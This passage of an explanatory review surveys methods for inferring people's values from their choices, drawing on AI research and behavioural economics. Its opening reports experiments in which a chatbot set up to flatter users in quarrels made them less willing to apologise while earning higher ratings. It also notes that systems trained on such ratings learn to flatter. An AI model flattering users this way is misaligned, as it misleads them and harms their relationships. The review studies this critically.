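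The researchers then asked 804 people to imagine themselves in such a quarrel and read either flattering or unflattering advice about it. Another 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own, over eight rounds, with a chatbot set up either to endorse what they had done or not to. In the real quarrels, the flattered group rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. The effects were larger for imagined quarrels. In both experiments, people rated the flattering advice about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more, and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the final version in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

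One possible reason for the effect is that the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often. Neither of the two earlier experiments included a group that got no advice, so part of the effect may have come from unflattering advice making people more willing to apologise, rather than flattery making them less willing. The experiments also measured whether people intended to apologise, not whether they did. Nobody heard the other side of the real quarrels, so some of the people who felt they were in the right may not have owed an apology.

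A high rating is ambiguous even when it is sincere. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was wrong to miss his brother's wedding, and he gives a thumbs-up when it tells him that he did what was right for him. If he wanted comfort, the rating shows something he values. If he wanted an honest opinion and thinks he received one, the rating is based on a mistaken belief. A system that learns from the rating will flatter him again in either case.

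### What clicks and ratings get right

Designers have good reasons to keep using this evidence. Clicks cost almost nothing to collect, whereas surveys produce so few answers that companies struggle to use them to predict what each user wants. Ratings also catch plain failures because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

People can also be more honest in what they do than in what they say. They have little reason to fake their viewing habits, but they may answer a survey with what they wish were true, or what they think the researcher wants to hear. In Berman and Kupor's study, many people who called cutting down rain forest unacceptable still chose to do it. Someone who says he wants documentaries but watches comedies every evening may be describing a real ideal, but a service that offered him only documentaries would suit him badly.

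*The Inversion Problem* notes that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones in familiar and predictable situations. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement brings users close to the greatest possible benefit if none of the content is very hard to stop consuming and all of it has roughly the same value. Those conditions might hold for a library of recipes, but probably not for a feed that mixes friends' news with political quarrels.

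Some kinds of behaviour are better evidence of people's values than others. *The Inversion Problem* suggests comparing clicks, which can be automatic, with more deliberate acts such as finishing an article or commenting on it. In the findings from X, reposts support the idea that deliberate acts are better evidence, but replies do not. Replies take more effort than likes, yet they matched people's stated values less well. Effort shows that a post mattered to someone, but not whether they supported or opposed it.

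Companies can both watch what people do and ask them what they want. Milli and colleagues report that experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to stay. The experts were describing their own industry's practice, but if they are right, a company may sometimes gain by giving people more of what they say they want.

### Deeper values and surface preferences

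Even if every choice were calm and sincere, a system would still have to work out what the person valued in the option they chose. Suppose a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude that she values understanding her options, or that she likes family doctors. Only the first conclusion would help it choose a surgeon for her.

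In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models infer deeper values or surface preferences from a user's choices. They showed each model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an invented user between two AI assistants. In one set, the user always chose an assistant that avoided harm and wrote formally over one that put justice first and wrote informally. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoided harm or a formal one that put justice first. The score is the share of predictions that follow the deeper value instead of the surface preference, so guessing would score 0.50.

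| Model | Ordinary question | Told to follow the deeper value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The overall score was 0.30. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered the score to 0.25, apparently because the surface features kept coming up in their reasoning. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so these results may not apply to current systems.

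The examples fit both explanations equally well, so a low score on the ordinary question is not exactly an error. The score measures which explanation a model assumes when the examples favour neither. Giving the models 40 examples instead of five made almost no difference because the extra examples did not favour the deeper value either. The results are harder to excuse when the instructions told the models to follow the deeper value, because the question then had a right answer. The models could recognise which option expressed which value when the researchers named the values, so their difficulty seems to lie in working out the value from the examples.

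The benchmark gives little evidence about how people's values show up in their choices. Its users are invented and feel nothing, and real values and surface preferences rarely coincide perfectly. It also tests what models infer from examples in a prompt, not what they would learn from training on such choices. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that people who knew which value a user held could predict the user's choice 91 percent of the time, but they did not ask people to infer the value, as the models had to.

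Newer work suggests that assumptions about which features matter can help AI systems infer people's values from their choices. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, note that the usual statistical models treat every difference between two options as an equally likely reason for a choice. If a student picks Brown University over Penn State, these models treat alphabetical order as just as likely a reason as class size, though the student probably likes small classes. The researchers had a language model list reasons for choosing each option in a set of moral dilemmas, then condensed these into ten dimensions, such as privacy. A preference model limited to the ten dimensions predicted people's further choices better than one limited to randomly chosen features. The same was true for films, and letting people correct the model's inferences could improve its predictions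 further. The two experiments had about 450 participants each.

Adding a dimension for guilt might also improve predictions of people's choices, so these predictive gains do not show that the model had identified what people value on reflection.

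## Correcting for the psychology of the chooser

A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, then works through several nights and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that people choose well, apart from random slips, might conclude that the student enjoys losing sleep. If the observer knows that people underestimate how long tasks take, they can conclude instead that the student wanted to finish on time. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues use a case like this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) to show why the observer's model of how people choose matters.

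AI researchers and economists have developed several corrections of this kind, all of which still aim to recover preferences from choices. Since behaviour alone is not enough to separate values from biases, each correction also needs a normative assumption about which is which.

### A walk past a donut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people who give in to temptation. They used hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and k measures how impatient the person is. Suppose that k is 1 for a woman on her way to lunch, that a donut is worth 6 to her, and that a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 11. The discounted values change as she walks:

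| Where she is | Donut | Café, direct route | Café, long way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.50 (3 steps away) | 1.83 (5 steps) | 1.57 (6 steps) |
| One step from the donut shop | 3.00 (1 step) | 2.75 (3 steps) | |

At the start she prefers the café, so she takes the direct route, which passes the donut shop. One step from the shop, she prefers the donut and goes in. Evans and colleagues call someone who doesn't foresee this change naive. A sophisticated person knows that the direct route will end in a donut, worth only 1.50 to her at the start, so she takes the longer route to a café meal worth 1.57.

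To infer preferences, the observer considers many possible people, who differ in what they like, how impatient and how random they are, what they believe, and whether they foresee temptation. The observer works out how likely each of them would be to take the woman's route, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that she is like that person. Evans and colleagues tried this on three walks, two ending at a donut shop and one at the café. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. A model without temptation implied that the walker preferred donuts and had gone to the café by chance.

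A probability of 0.59 is not much better than a coin toss, but it rises if the observer initially believes that people seldom act at random. The method needs a map and several choices made at different distances from the temptation. Even then, a detour might mean that the walker likes long walks, or wanted noodles and didn't know that the noodle shop was closed. The method also makes the normative assumption that the undiscounted numbers, 6 and 11, represent what the person values and that impatience is a bias.

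People seem to share this assumption. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people two walks that suggested the walker liked the café, then a third that either ended at the donut shop or took the long way round. On average, people rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it, respectively, as the most plausible explanations. This is evidence of how people interpret each other's choices, but it doesn't show that their interpretations are right.

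### When a bias makes choices more revealing

A person's bias can help an observer who understands it to infer what the person values. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated a driver who has to merge into a lane with other cars. A driver who plans well merges between two cars whether or not they care about speed, so an observer can't tell from the merge whether they do. A driver who looks only a moment ahead merges if they care little about speed, but swerves off the road to overtake if they care a lot.

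The observer in this simulation chose among four possible reward functions. It gave the true one a probability of about 25 percent, no better than guessing, after watching drivers who planned seven steps ahead, and about 50 percent after watching drivers who planned three steps ahead. Chan and colleagues found that, in small artificial environments, all but one of the biases they tried made choices more informative than perfectly rational ones when the bias had the right strength.

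The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When the observer applied the Boltzmann rule to short-sighted people, the inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their choices. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was often much better than assuming the Boltzmann rule.

Guilt might work like short-sightedness in the driving example. Suppose two shoppers are in a hurry and neither would give to a charity unasked. If a spoken request makes only the shopper who cares about the charity feel guilty, a gift after the request reveals that concern, which their behaviour without the request did not. The gift reveals much less if the request makes everybody feel equally guilty, so the observer has to know whether the guilt depends on caring about the charity.

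Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody has an independent record of what real people want. If an experimenter started with the wrong theory of someone's biases, the answer used to check the method would be wrong too.

### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data. They trained a neural network to imitate the planner, the process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, and then searched for the rewards that would make the network behave as the person did. Their method assumes that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that the observer knows what the person wants in some of those tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

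They tested the method on simulated people with 12 combinations of bias and randomness, who moved through 8,000 small mazes. They then measured the share of the possible reward that a machine earned when it acted on the inferred rewards. On average, the machine earned 90 percent when it had learned the planner from tasks with known rewards, 86 percent when it had started from a near-optimal planner, 80 percent when it assumed Boltzmann choice, and 67 percent when it assumed perfect choice.

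The neural network planned only approximately, which lowered its score. When the simulated people were perfectly rational, an exact planning calculation scored 98 percent and the learned planners about 87 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. But the exact calculation is not a safe alternative, because it scored less than 9 percent with some of the people who chose randomly.

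Without the assumption of near-optimality, the machine did far worse, earning about 3 percent of the possible reward, although it predicted people's moves better than before. When the people were perfectly rational, it predicted 72 percent of their moves in new mazes, compared with 60 to 64 percent for the versions that earned far more reward. An engineer who chose among these systems by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about what people wanted.

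The method is hard to apply to emotional choices. An observer may know what someone wants in a game of tennis, but the way they play is unlikely to show how guilt affects them when a fundraiser calls. Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) extended this research by taking the rewards as known and inferring what drivers fail to notice. In a test with 1,000 simulated drivers, the method estimated a tendency to overlook traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to overlook parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty in the simulation that drivers attended to parked cars even if they tended to overlook them. The study also used real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, but the drivers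 were still simulated.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. If the observer knows only that the person's mistakes become negligible on average, they can identify the person's best option, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better it is than the others. If the person follows the Boltzmann rule with estimates that improve over time, the observer can also recover the strength of the preferences, given β and a fixed total for the rewards.

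Rawat and Rust describe a 2020 model by William Hoiles and colleagues that used real behaviour, comments on YouTube, to infer both what people wanted and how much effort it took them to pay attention. But Rawat and Rust wrote in August 2026 that there was "relatively little work" on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality.

### Emotions that change the weights

Anger and guilt can change what matters to a person without changing how soon any reward arrives. One way to represent this is to give the person several goals and let emotion set the weight of each. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, built an artificial agent that works like this. In situation s it takes the action a that maximises

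$$\sum_i w_i(s)\,Q_i(s,a,w)$$

where w_i(s) is the current weight on goal i. Q_i is how much the agent can expect to achieve of that goal after taking the action, if it keeps the same weights.

The agent moved around a grid collecting fruit, which counted as achievement, and batteries, which gave it energy. A neural network learned by trial and error which weights would keep the agent going longest. In one run, the agent put nearly all the weight on energy at first, switched to fruit after finding a battery, and switched back when its energy ran low. On average, the agent survived 15.0 steps, compared with 12.9 for the best fixed weights and 16.0 for an agent that pursued only survival. Liu and colleagues call the weights emotional preferences but don't claim to have modelled human emotion as a whole.

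Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving*, calculated how pleasant and how tense a situation would feel to a simulated driver. The situation feels less pleasant when things go worse than the driver expected, and tenser when a collision becomes harder to predict. The results resembled patterns reported in earlier research on similar situations. The model calculates these feelings from the driver's predictions, but they do not change the driver's goals.

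Neither team fitted its model to real people's choices, and doing so would not by itself identify anyone's values. Suppose a man puts more weight on keeping the peace when he is calm and more on correcting an insult when he is angry. A model with two sets of weights could predict which email he will send in each mood, but an assistant that answers his email would still have to know which weights to use. Liu and colleagues could judge their agent's weights by how long it survived. To judge the man's weights the same way, an observer would need to know what higher goal they should serve.

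### Preferences that survive a change of circumstances

In "Beyond Revealed Preference" (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that needs no model of the mind. Option x counts as better than option y only if the person never chooses y when x is also available, whatever the circumstances. Suppose Paul has $20, which he can keep or give to a food bank or an opera house:

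| Paul's options | Asked by letter | Asked in person |
|---|---|---|
| Food bank or keep the money | Keeps it | Food bank |
| Opera house or keep the money | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Food bank or opera house | Food bank | Food bank |
| All three | Keeps it | Food bank |

Under the rule, giving to the food bank and keeping the money are both better for Paul than giving to the opera house. The rule doesn't rank those two options against each other, because his choice between them depends on how the charity asks. The ranking can be incomplete in this way, but it can't be circular. If x were better than y, y better than z, and z better than x, Paul could not choose anything from a menu of all three.

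The rule needs choices between the same options in many different circumstances, and each new circumstance either leaves the ranking unchanged or adds a gap. If Paul once gives to the opera house because he has misread the form, the rule no longer ranks it below the food bank. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow the observer to discard choices when there is other evidence that the person misunderstood the options. This is sensible for a misread form, but to rank the food bank against keeping the money, the observer has to discard either Paul's choices in person or his choices by letter. That again requires judging whether guilt or distance distorts his choices.

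In "Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects" (2020), Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck use people whose choices do not depend on how someone presents the options. Suppose a company offers to deduct a monthly donation from its employees' pay. It randomly divides them into two groups, and 30 percent donate when they have to sign up, while 80 percent donate when they have to opt out. If nobody does the opposite of what the default encourages, 30 percent would donate in either case, 20 percent would refuse in either case, and the other 50 percent follow the default. Among the people who choose consistently, the share who prefer to donate is

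$$\frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.20} = 60\%$$

The share for the whole company could be anywhere from 30 to 80 percent. To narrow that range, the economist must assume something about the employees who follow the default, for example that they have the same preferences as consistent colleagues of the same age and income.

The normative assumption is that people who choose the same way under both defaults choose what they prefer, and that the default itself doesn't matter to them. This assumption fits a dull choice between two pension funds better than a choice about whether to donate. Cancelling a gift to a children's hospital can feel mean even if not signing up to give one doesn't, so the default may be part of what the employee is choosing.

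### Choosing fewer options

People sometimes reveal a temptation by avoiding it. In "Temptation and Self-Control" (2001), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer modelled a person who chooses a menu first and an option from it later. Let u(x) be how good option x is for the person's aims and v(x) how tempting it is. A menu A is worth

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

The person chooses the option with the greatest u + v. The last term subtracts the strongest temptation on the menu, so having to resist temptation makes the person worse off.

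Suppose a salad has u = 5 and v = 0, and a cake has u = 2 and v = 2. A restaurant that serves only salad is worth 5 to the diner. One that serves both is worth 3, because she still orders the salad but loses 2 by resisting the cake. She eats salad in both restaurants, so an observer who saw only her meals would miss the temptation, but could infer it from her preference for the restaurant with fewer options.

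But people may want fewer options for other reasons. Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2020), in *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change*, mention a rival theory by Todd Sarver, in which people avoid options because they expect to regret their choice. In "Ashamed to Be Selfish" (2012), David Dillenberger and Philipp Sadowski describe how people may avoid situations where they could be generous because they would be ashamed to act selfishly. The supermarket shoppers who avoided the bell ringer fit both this theory and Gul and Pesendorfer's.

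Some people choose to restrict their own later choices. "Tying Odysseus to the Mast" (2006), by Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin, describes a bank in the Philippines that offered customers an account that locked their savings until a date or an amount they had chosen. Although the account paid no extra interest, 28 percent accepted. "Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is" (2010), by Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, describes a trial that offered smokers an account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. About 11 percent signed up, and the offer raised the share who passed by 3 percentage points. The sign-ups are good evidence that some smokers want to quit, although their daily purchases suggest the opposite. That inference assumes that signing the contract reflects a smoker's values better than later wanting a cigarette does.

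Accepting a commitment contract is weaker evidence of what a person values than it looks. For "Who Chooses Commitment?" (2022), Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered such contracts to 1,248 gym members. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. No one can sensibly need both contracts, so some members probably signed because they misjudged the contracts or thought they ought to accept.

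### A warning on the door

DellaVigna, List and Malmendier used avoidance to separate motives for giving. Their fundraisers near Chicago surprised some households and warned others with a flyer, which sometimes had a "do not disturb" box. A surprise visit cannot distinguish a household that enjoys giving from one that gives because refusing is unpleasant, but a warning can:

| Household | Surprise visit | Flyer | Flyer with a box |
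|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys giving at the door | Gives | Tries to be at home, and gives | Leaves the box blank, and gives |
| Gives only because refusing is unpleasant | Gives | Tends to avoid the visit | Ticks the box |

Fewer people opened the door and fewer gave small gifts, which suggests that many households belonged in the second row. To express the discomfort of refusing in dollars, the economists used flyers that offered other households up to $10 for answering a survey, which showed how much money it takes to change whether people stay at home. They estimated the discomfort of refusing an out-of-state charity at about $1.40, less than half the figure for the local children's hospital. They also estimated that their campaigns left the households worse off on average.

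The experiment shows that many donors want fundraisers' visits less than their gifts at the door suggest. Unlike Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the design can also explain why a choice changes with the circumstances, because people chose whether to face those circumstances. The normative assumption is that a household's choice about the visit, made with no fundraiser present, shows what the household wants.

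The model does not explain why refusing is unpleasant. One woman may tick the box to avoid being asked because she is afraid of looking mean. Another may tick it because she believes she ought to give when asked, much as a person might avoid making a promise they would feel bound to keep. The model could assign both women the same cost of refusing, although only the second woman's discomfort comes from her view of how she ought to act. The results are also averages, so a charity cannot use them to identify which of its donors would rather not have opened the door.

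### Changing what counts

When people change their preferences, they can also reveal which ones they approve of. Boissonnet and colleagues describe an employer who prefers white candidates to equally qualified Black ones without realising it. She learns about discrimination and sees that race has been affecting her decisions. If she then stops taking race into account, she reveals a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have.

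Their model builds on Franz Dietrich and Christian List's theory, in which people compare options only by the attributes that matter to them. A person who becomes aware of an attribute, such as "experienced" or "college educated", can make it relevant or irrelevant, but the underlying ranking never changes. This makes the theory testable, because it would be wrong if the employer reversed a choice between two candidates without becoming aware of anything new.

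Ruth, the invented donor, gives more often in person than by letter, and the relevant attribute might be that a fundraiser is watching. Suppose somebody shows her how much this affects her giving. If she then gives as rarely in person as by letter, that would support the view that guilt was distorting her choices. If she instead gives as often by letter as in person, she may have decided that her earlier refusals were the mistake.

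The basic version of the theory needs a great deal of data, because it assumes that the observer knows what the person would choose from every possible menu in every period. Three yes-or-no attributes give seven kinds of candidate and 127 possible shortlists, and five attributes give more than two billion shortlists. The theory's normative assumption is that people change their preferences towards ones they consider better. But if the employer were only afraid of a lawsuit, her hiring would change in the same way without any change in her values.

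### Is there a rational agent inside?

Many of these corrections assume that a person has stable preferences which some influence hides. Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, tested a correction for inattention in an experiment where participants chose between two options, one of which consisted of coins and coloured boxes that he would exchange for cash. He therefore knew how much each item should matter to them. Yet changes in one item affected their choices most, and equally valuable changes in the others had 25 to 89 percent less effect.

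When Conlon told participants what an item was worth, they responded to it 69 percent more, even though most already knew. This can mislead an economist who uses information to measure preferences. When he told participants about a coin, they seemed to value boxes at 31 percent of their true worth relative to coins, but when he told them about a box, they seemed to value boxes at 147 percent. He corrected for this by running both experiments in parallel and comparing the response to coins after information about coins with the response to boxes after information about boxes. The resulting estimate was within 11 percent of the true value. The method assumes that information draws equal attention to each item, which was roughly true here.

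Outside the laboratory, people's choices rarely have a known cash value. Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, argues that there may then be no true preference to recover. Economists who correct for biases treat a person as if a perfectly rational agent were trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology, and try to work out what that agent would choose. Sugden, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux object that these economists don't say how the agent reasons, or why correct reasoning would always lead it to rank one option above the other.

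Sugden considers people choosing between a Mars bar and an apple for next week. They think more about energy and taste when hungry, and more about health when full. To find the true preference, an economist would have to say how much attention each consideration deserves. Giving them equal attention does not solve the problem, because the result would depend on whether health and slimness count as one consideration or two. The economist also cannot define the right amount of attention as whatever leads to the true preference, since that would be circular. Sugden concludes that the psychology that explains the choice also explains what the person wants, and that positing a further, true preference adds nothing to the explanation.

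This is a serious objection to any method that promises a complete ranking. It is less damaging to Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which leaves options unranked when the choice between them depends on the circumstances, but it applies again once an analyst discards some choices as mistakes. It also doesn't show that every choice is as good as any other. Someone who eats wasabi believing it is avocado has made a mistake, whether or not they have a complete ranking.

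DesRoches's *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* offers an answer that does not need a perfectly rational inner agent. Joe is choosing between cake and fruit in a cafeteria. Hausman had supposed that Joe cares about his health and regrets his sugar binges, so he truly prefers the fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden replied that Joe may also value small pleasures and acting spontaneously. He thinks about pleasure when he sees the cake and about his waistline when he looks in a mirror, and nothing shows that his judgment at the mirror is the right one.

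DesRoches replies that Joe may have a value commitment to his health. This would be a commitment that Joe thinks he has good reason for, feels positively about, and keeps across situations and when he reflects on it. It would give him a plan for what to eat over time. Choosing the cake is then a mistake if it doesn't fit the plan, and an observer can say so without knowing how an ideal reasoner would rank cake and fruit. DesRoches does not claim that people have such commitments for every choice.

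DesRoches argues that Joe should be resolute, sticking to his plan even if he wants the cake when he sees it. He could instead protect himself in advance, for instance by drinking a litre of water to reduce his craving, but that is uncomfortable. Methods that look for temptation can miss resolute people. Evans and colleagues' model includes naive and sophisticated people but no resolute ones. If the woman on her way to lunch simply walked past the donut shop, an observer who knew that k was 1 and a donut was worth 6 would conclude that the café was worth more than 12 to her, although it was worth 11 and she was keeping to her plan. An observer who looked for commitment devices would find none.

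Value commitments are a better standard than calmness or consistency, because they come from the person and allow for principles as well as pleasures. But they can conflict. Huck Finn had a lasting concern for Jim and an equally lasting belief that helping him was wrong, so stability alone doesn't favour either. An observer also has to find out what the commitment is. If Joe eats cake every Friday, he may have a plan that allows it or he may be breaking his plan, and an observer couldn't tell which from his lunches alone.

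## Inferring and asking for reasons as well as choices

An observer who can't tell whether Joe's Friday cake fits his plan for healthy eating could ask him why he eats it. Joe might say that he eats it to spend time with his colleagues, and that he cares about friendship as well as health. The observer can then predict that Joe will skip the cake if his colleagues take up Friday walks instead, a prediction the observer couldn't have made from his lunches alone. But Joe may have made up the reason because he likes cake.

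AI researchers seldom ask why people prefer what they do. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on giving AI systems human values and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. Their sample probably overrepresents such papers, because they built it from papers that cite four well-known works, at least three of which are about learning from human feedback.

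### Concepts behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. They call preference a thin concept because it ranks one option above another without specifying how it is better. Honesty, helpfulness, beauty and health are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. Someone who calls a reply honest is describing it and usually praising it too.

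Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a designer would oversimplify concepts such as honesty by treating them as features of an option, like the length of a route, for a reward function to weigh. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, a person has to work out what somebody else is trying to do and whether the action brings them closer to it.

Using a reward function also assumes that people can always trade one value against another. In one of their examples, a person must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may be unable to rank these options, but that doesn't make them equally good. If they were, an extra $100 in the second country would be enough to decide the choice, and it probably wouldn't be.

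### Evaluate, weigh, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-stage model of decisions. A person first evaluates each option by each concept that applies, then weighs these evaluations against one another in light of the situation. This weighing may leave some options unranked. Finally, the person chooses an action that fits the ranking.

Clara's friend has written a novel and asks her what she thinks of it. She finds the middle dull, and evaluates three possible replies out of ten:

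| Reply | Honesty | Helpfulness | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise the whole book | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Praise the opening and leave out the rest | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Say that the middle drags | 9 | 7 | 3 |

Clara rules out any reply that scores below 5 for honesty, then adds up the helpfulness and kindness scores of the rest. This excludes praising the whole book. Praising the opening scores 9 and criticising the middle scores 10, so she tells her friend that the middle drags.

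If the book had already gone to print, criticism would no longer help. The helpfulness of both remaining replies would drop to 1, so praising the opening would score 8 and criticising the middle would score 4. Clara would therefore praise the opening, even though she weighs her values as before. An observer who had learned only that she prefers criticism to praise would have predicted this choice incorrectly.

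But Clara might praise the whole book, for any of several reasons. She may have persuaded herself that praise would help, which is a matter of evaluation. She may give kindness more weight with this friend. Or dread of his disappointment may have overcome her when she had to decide. The model represents each of these influences separately, but her reply doesn't show which one led to the praise.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may reveal too little about people's concepts. They suggest drawing on language models, which have learned from text how people use words like "helpful". They also accept that people often act from habit without going through the stages, and that a reason may justify an action without having caused it. An assistant could still use such reasons to act in ways the person would defend, but it will make mistakes if it treats a justification as a cause.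 If Clara praised the book out of dread but says she did it out of kindness, an assistant that believes her and answers her letters will keep flattering people she would happily have criticised in writing.

### Norms that people share

An observer can infer some reasons by watching many people instead of one. "Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior" (2019), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and Desmond Ong, models an observer who assumes that people's desires differ but that a norm constrains everyone in the same setting. Their model closely predicted how people inferred norms in two scenarios.

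Suppose the observer starts out 10 percent confident that there is a norm against taking the last apple in the bowl. If there is, 90 percent of guests will leave the apple, and if there isn't, only half will, because the other half want it. When one guest leaves the apple, the observer's confidence in the norm rises to 17 percent. When six guests in a row leave it, on different evenings, it rises to 79 percent, because it is unlikely that none of the six wanted it.

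The method separates what one person wants from what influences everybody, but the shared influence need not be a norm. For example, all six apples might have been bruised. If most shoppers feel guilty when a bell ringer speaks to them, their gifts will look like obedience to a rule. Some guests may also follow a real norm only because they fear the host's disapproval.

Groups can also differ in how much they help others. "Culturally-Attuned AI" (2025), by Nigini Oliveira and colleagues, had 190 white and 110 Latino adults in the United States play an online cooking game. Players could give ingredients to another player who had a harder task, though doing so reduced their own score. The Latino group gave more on average. A system trained on that group's play with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) also gave more, including in a new situation that involved donating money. The learned reward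 function can represent how much a group helps, but not whether sympathy, duty or discomfort motivated its members.

### Learning how much each value weighs

Other researchers start from a list of named values and try to learn how much each person cares about them. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) present a system that first learns what each value means in a particular setting, from experts who compare two courses of action by that value alone. It then uses IRL to infer from an agent's behavior how much weight the agent gives each value.

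In their example, a driver chooses between a route through the city centre and a highway. The centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency counts twice as much as sustainability, the totals are

$$2(-1.8) - 2.0 = -5.6 \qquad 2(-2.1) - 1.2 = -5.4$$

so the driver takes the highway. An observer who saw only this choice might conclude that the driver cares more about sustainability, although efficiency has twice the weight.

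They tested the method in two simulated worlds. In one, firefighters in a burning tower balanced professionalism against saving lives at any risk. In the other, drivers crossed part of Shanghai's road network, caring to different degrees about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The system received 10,000 comparisons for each of the firefighters' values and 7,000 for each of the drivers'. It learned the meaning of the drivers' values almost perfectly, because each was a simple sum of quantities such as travel time. It did less well with the firefighters' values, which depended on the circumstances.

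Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues supplied the list of values by hand and assumed that everyone means the same thing by each one. They also assumed that people add up their values with fixed positive weights, and that anything else matters only when two options tie. The simulated drivers were never frightened or angry. If a real driver took the highway because she had once crashed in the city centre, the method would record her fear as concern for sustainability. The researchers say they still have to find out how well the model fits real people.

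In a companion paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of agents with similar values. They simulated 15 firefighters with five sets of weights and 28 drivers with fourteen. The system learned from each agent's comparisons of two courses of action, which showed the one the agent preferred overall and the one that better served each value. It sorted the firefighters into four or five groups and the drivers into four to six. On average, a group's ranking agreed with a member's own on 96.8 percent of comparisons for the firefighters and 90.8 percent for the drivers. But the system's learned measure of comfort agreed with the drivers' own on only 74.8 percent of comparisons. The system could therefore predict the drivers' overall preferences while often misjudging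 comfort, one of the values behind them.

### From one value to another

Most people have never done anything to show that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom, but anyone who knows that they value their health can infer it. De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines should likewise infer values from other values. An ordinary utility function doesn't support such inferences, because it can represent that a person values two things but not that they value one because of the other.

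On his account, the value of an outcome o is its value in itself, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \left( E[V(x_i) \mid o] - E[V(x_i) \mid \text{not } o] \right)$$

Each term in the sum is the difference between how well the person expects things to go, with respect to outcome xᵢ, if o happens and if it doesn't. His example is Miriam, who is deciding whether to get a flu vaccine. Suppose catching flu is worth −100 to her, staying well is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 percent to 2 percent. The vaccine is then worth −2 − (−10), or 8. If she also dislikes needles, and r(o) is −3, the total is 5 and she gets the vaccine. If she believed she was immune, the total would be −3 and she would not get it.

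De Font-Reaulx argues for this approach without testing it. Working backwards from a choice is harder than his example suggests, because Miriam might be getting vaccinated to protect her elderly father. The formula also carries over any mistakes in a person's beliefs. He leaves open what an assistant should do for a smoker who values cigarettes only because of a mistaken belief that they are harmless.

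The approach suits things that people value for their effects, but it is less suited to the man who kept his promise to return a ladder. An observer who gives the ladder's return a high r(o) could not predict from this whether he will lend a book as promised, unless the observer also knows that he thinks of both as promises.

### What people pay attention to

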